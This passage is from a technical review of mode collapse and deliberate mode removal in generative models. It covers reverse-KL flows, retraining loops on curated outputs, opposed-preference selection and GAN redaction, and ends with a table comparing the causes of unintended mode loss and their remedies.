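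Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, examined a simple linear flow trained to map one Gaussian mixture onto another. Although a rotation would have solved this task perfectly, the number of modes the flow learned under the reverse KL divergence depended on its random initial weights. The collapsed solutions were stable, so further training would not recover the missing modes. Flow matching, which trains on samples from the target, had no stable collapsed solutions, but it learned smaller modes progressively later, so a run that stops early can still miss them.

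These flows had to learn the target's modes during training, whereas a reference model already produces all the modes that fine-tuning should keep. The results therefore show that reverse-KL training can fail to learn a mode, but they are weaker evidence that it would lose one the model already produces.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Some narrowing happens without reinforcement learning. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, users pick a favourite, and the favourites end up in datasets that can train later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop. In each round, the current model produces K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and the next model trains on the picks.

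When K is large, this is the same process as repeated reweighting, and $t$ rounds give the tilted distribution with $\beta=1/t$. Each round uses maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL divergence from the selected data. The model's distribution still narrows because the selected data are narrower each time.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the ideal loop's distribution approaches the initial distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided those outputs have positive probability. Tilting approaches the same limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, so the ideal loop loses a wanted mode only if the reward is higher for some wanted modes than for others.

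It can be hard to see that a reward favors some classes over others. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded generated images according to how confident a classifier was in the class it chose. Although the reward didn't specify a class, the class proportions became increasingly unequal over 20 rounds of training because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data in each round were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

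Real data would prevent the unwanted mode from being removed if they contained it. With the same two-thirds share of real data, the probability of B in the four-mode example could never fall below $\tfrac23\times0.30=0.20$. If the developer first removes B from the real data, B's probability falls by at least a factor of three per round, and the real data keep pulling A, C and D back towards their original proportions.

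Selection by opposed preferences is another remedy. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *Embrace the Diversity*, proposed choosing between two rewards at random for each selection, using the first with probability $q$. For large K, one round multiplies the density of each output by the factor

$$\frac{q}{Z_1}\,e^{r_1(x)}+\frac{1-q}{Z_2}\,e^{r_2(x)},$$

where $Z_i$ is the current average of $e^{r_i}$. If the first reward's favourite mode becomes rare, $Z_1$ falls and the boost to that mode grows. Averaging the two rewards into one score would lack this correction, and the mode with the higher average would win in the end.

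In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues (2026) show that the loop settles on a mixture only if the favoured regions don't overlap, each reward is clearly lower in the region the other favours, and everything outside the two regions loses probability. As the gap between the rewards grows, the first mode's share approaches $q$. They also show that this share is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a compromise between two parties.

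The effect of a smaller gap is easy to calculate for two modes when each reward is $\Delta$ lower in the other's mode. Writing $\kappa=e^{-\Delta}$ and requiring that a round leave the first mode's share $a$ unchanged gives

$$a=\frac{q(1+\kappa)-\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

For $q=0.7$, the share is 0.703 when $\Delta=5$, 0.763 when $\Delta=2$ and 0.933 when $\Delta=1$. At $\Delta=1$, any $q$ above about 0.73 eliminates the second mode.

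The CIFAR-10 results also show a sharp loss of variety when one preference dominates. With two preferred classes, the entropy over classes was 1.098 nats at $q=0.5$ and 0.791 at $q=0.4$, but only 0.036 at $q=0.3$, about the same as with a single preference. A stable 30:70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.611, so the predicted mixture did not appear at $q=0.3$. One possible reason is that the gap between the rewards was too small.

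Opposed preferences protect only the modes that some reward favours. If one reward favours A and another favours C, D disappears along with B. A developer could define a separate reward for each of A, C and D and use them for selection 57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3% of the time, respectively. This would approximate the filtered distribution if the rewards were well separated. Unlike in tilting, the proportions would then come from the selection frequencies rather than the reference model.

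### Removing modes from adversarial networks

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, deliberately remove modes from GANs without a KL-regularised reward. They continue training a finished GAN but show the critic unwanted samples as additional fakes, so the generator scores poorly whenever it produces something similar. They prove that the ideal generator reproduces the training data restricted to allowed outputs, with the wanted modes in their original proportions. Tilting with a finite penalty would leave some probability on the unwanted mode and keep the wanted modes in the reference model's proportions instead of the data's.

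Redaction differs from deleting the unwanted examples and retraining. Kong and Chaudhuri illustrate this with a standard Gaussian whose tails beyond ±1.5, which hold 13.4% of the probability, are unwanted. Deleting the tail samples from a large dataset and fitting a new Gaussian to the rest still leaves about 4.3% of the probability there, because a Gaussian's density cannot drop to zero at a cutoff.

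In their image tests, redaction reduced the share of zeros among generated handwritten digits from 11% to less than 0.01%, and the share of aeroplanes on CIFAR-10 from 13% to about 1%. They measured overall image quality but not the shares of the other nine classes. In their pictures, starting noise that used to produce a zero gradually came to produce a similar-looking digit, which suggests that the probability moved to look-alikes. If most of the removed samples move this way, the remaining classes do not all grow by the same factor.

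*Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and colleagues, 2023) removes unwanted outputs from a generator without using the original training data. A user marks some generated samples as unwanted, and a copy of the generator learns to produce only those. The original generator then trains on the acceptable samples, with an added loss term that pushes its weights away from the copy's. On a ring of eight Gaussians, this removed two clusters. The scatter plot shows that the other six survived, but not whether they kept their proportions.

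On handwritten digits, one version of the method removed 99.3% of the 1s, 96.2% of the 4s and 95.2% of the 8s. A baseline that adapted the generator to acceptable samples without the push removed 90.9%, 82.8% and 92.7%. With the push, FID (distance from real images) was 9.7, 10.2 and 8.9, compared with about 5 for models retrained from scratch without the digit. The push acts on weights, and the distance between weights does not show which outputs gain or lose probability, whereas tilting fixes the ideal share of every mode.

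The table compares the causes of unintended mode loss, including those in reward fine-tuning.

| Setting | What drives the loss | Is the ideal solution itself narrow? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | The critic scores samples one at a time, and training can cycle | No | Paired loss or unrolling |
| Variational inference, simple family | Covering all modes would also fill the gaps between them | Yes, within that family | Richer family or rotation |
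| Variational inference, flexible family | Training settles in a collapsed solution | No | Flow matching, if target samples exist |
| Retraining on outputs selected by one reward | Reward differences accumulate each round | Yes, unless the wanted modes tie | Real data without the unwanted mode, or opposed preferences |
| Reward fine-tuning, unequal wanted rewards | A low $\beta$ magnifies the differences | Yes, at low $\beta$ | Equal rewards for wanted modes, or a higher $\beta$ |
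| Reward fine-tuning, equal wanted rewards | Softmax updates and sampling drift | No, with a KL penalty | KL penalty, or an objective that sets the proportions |
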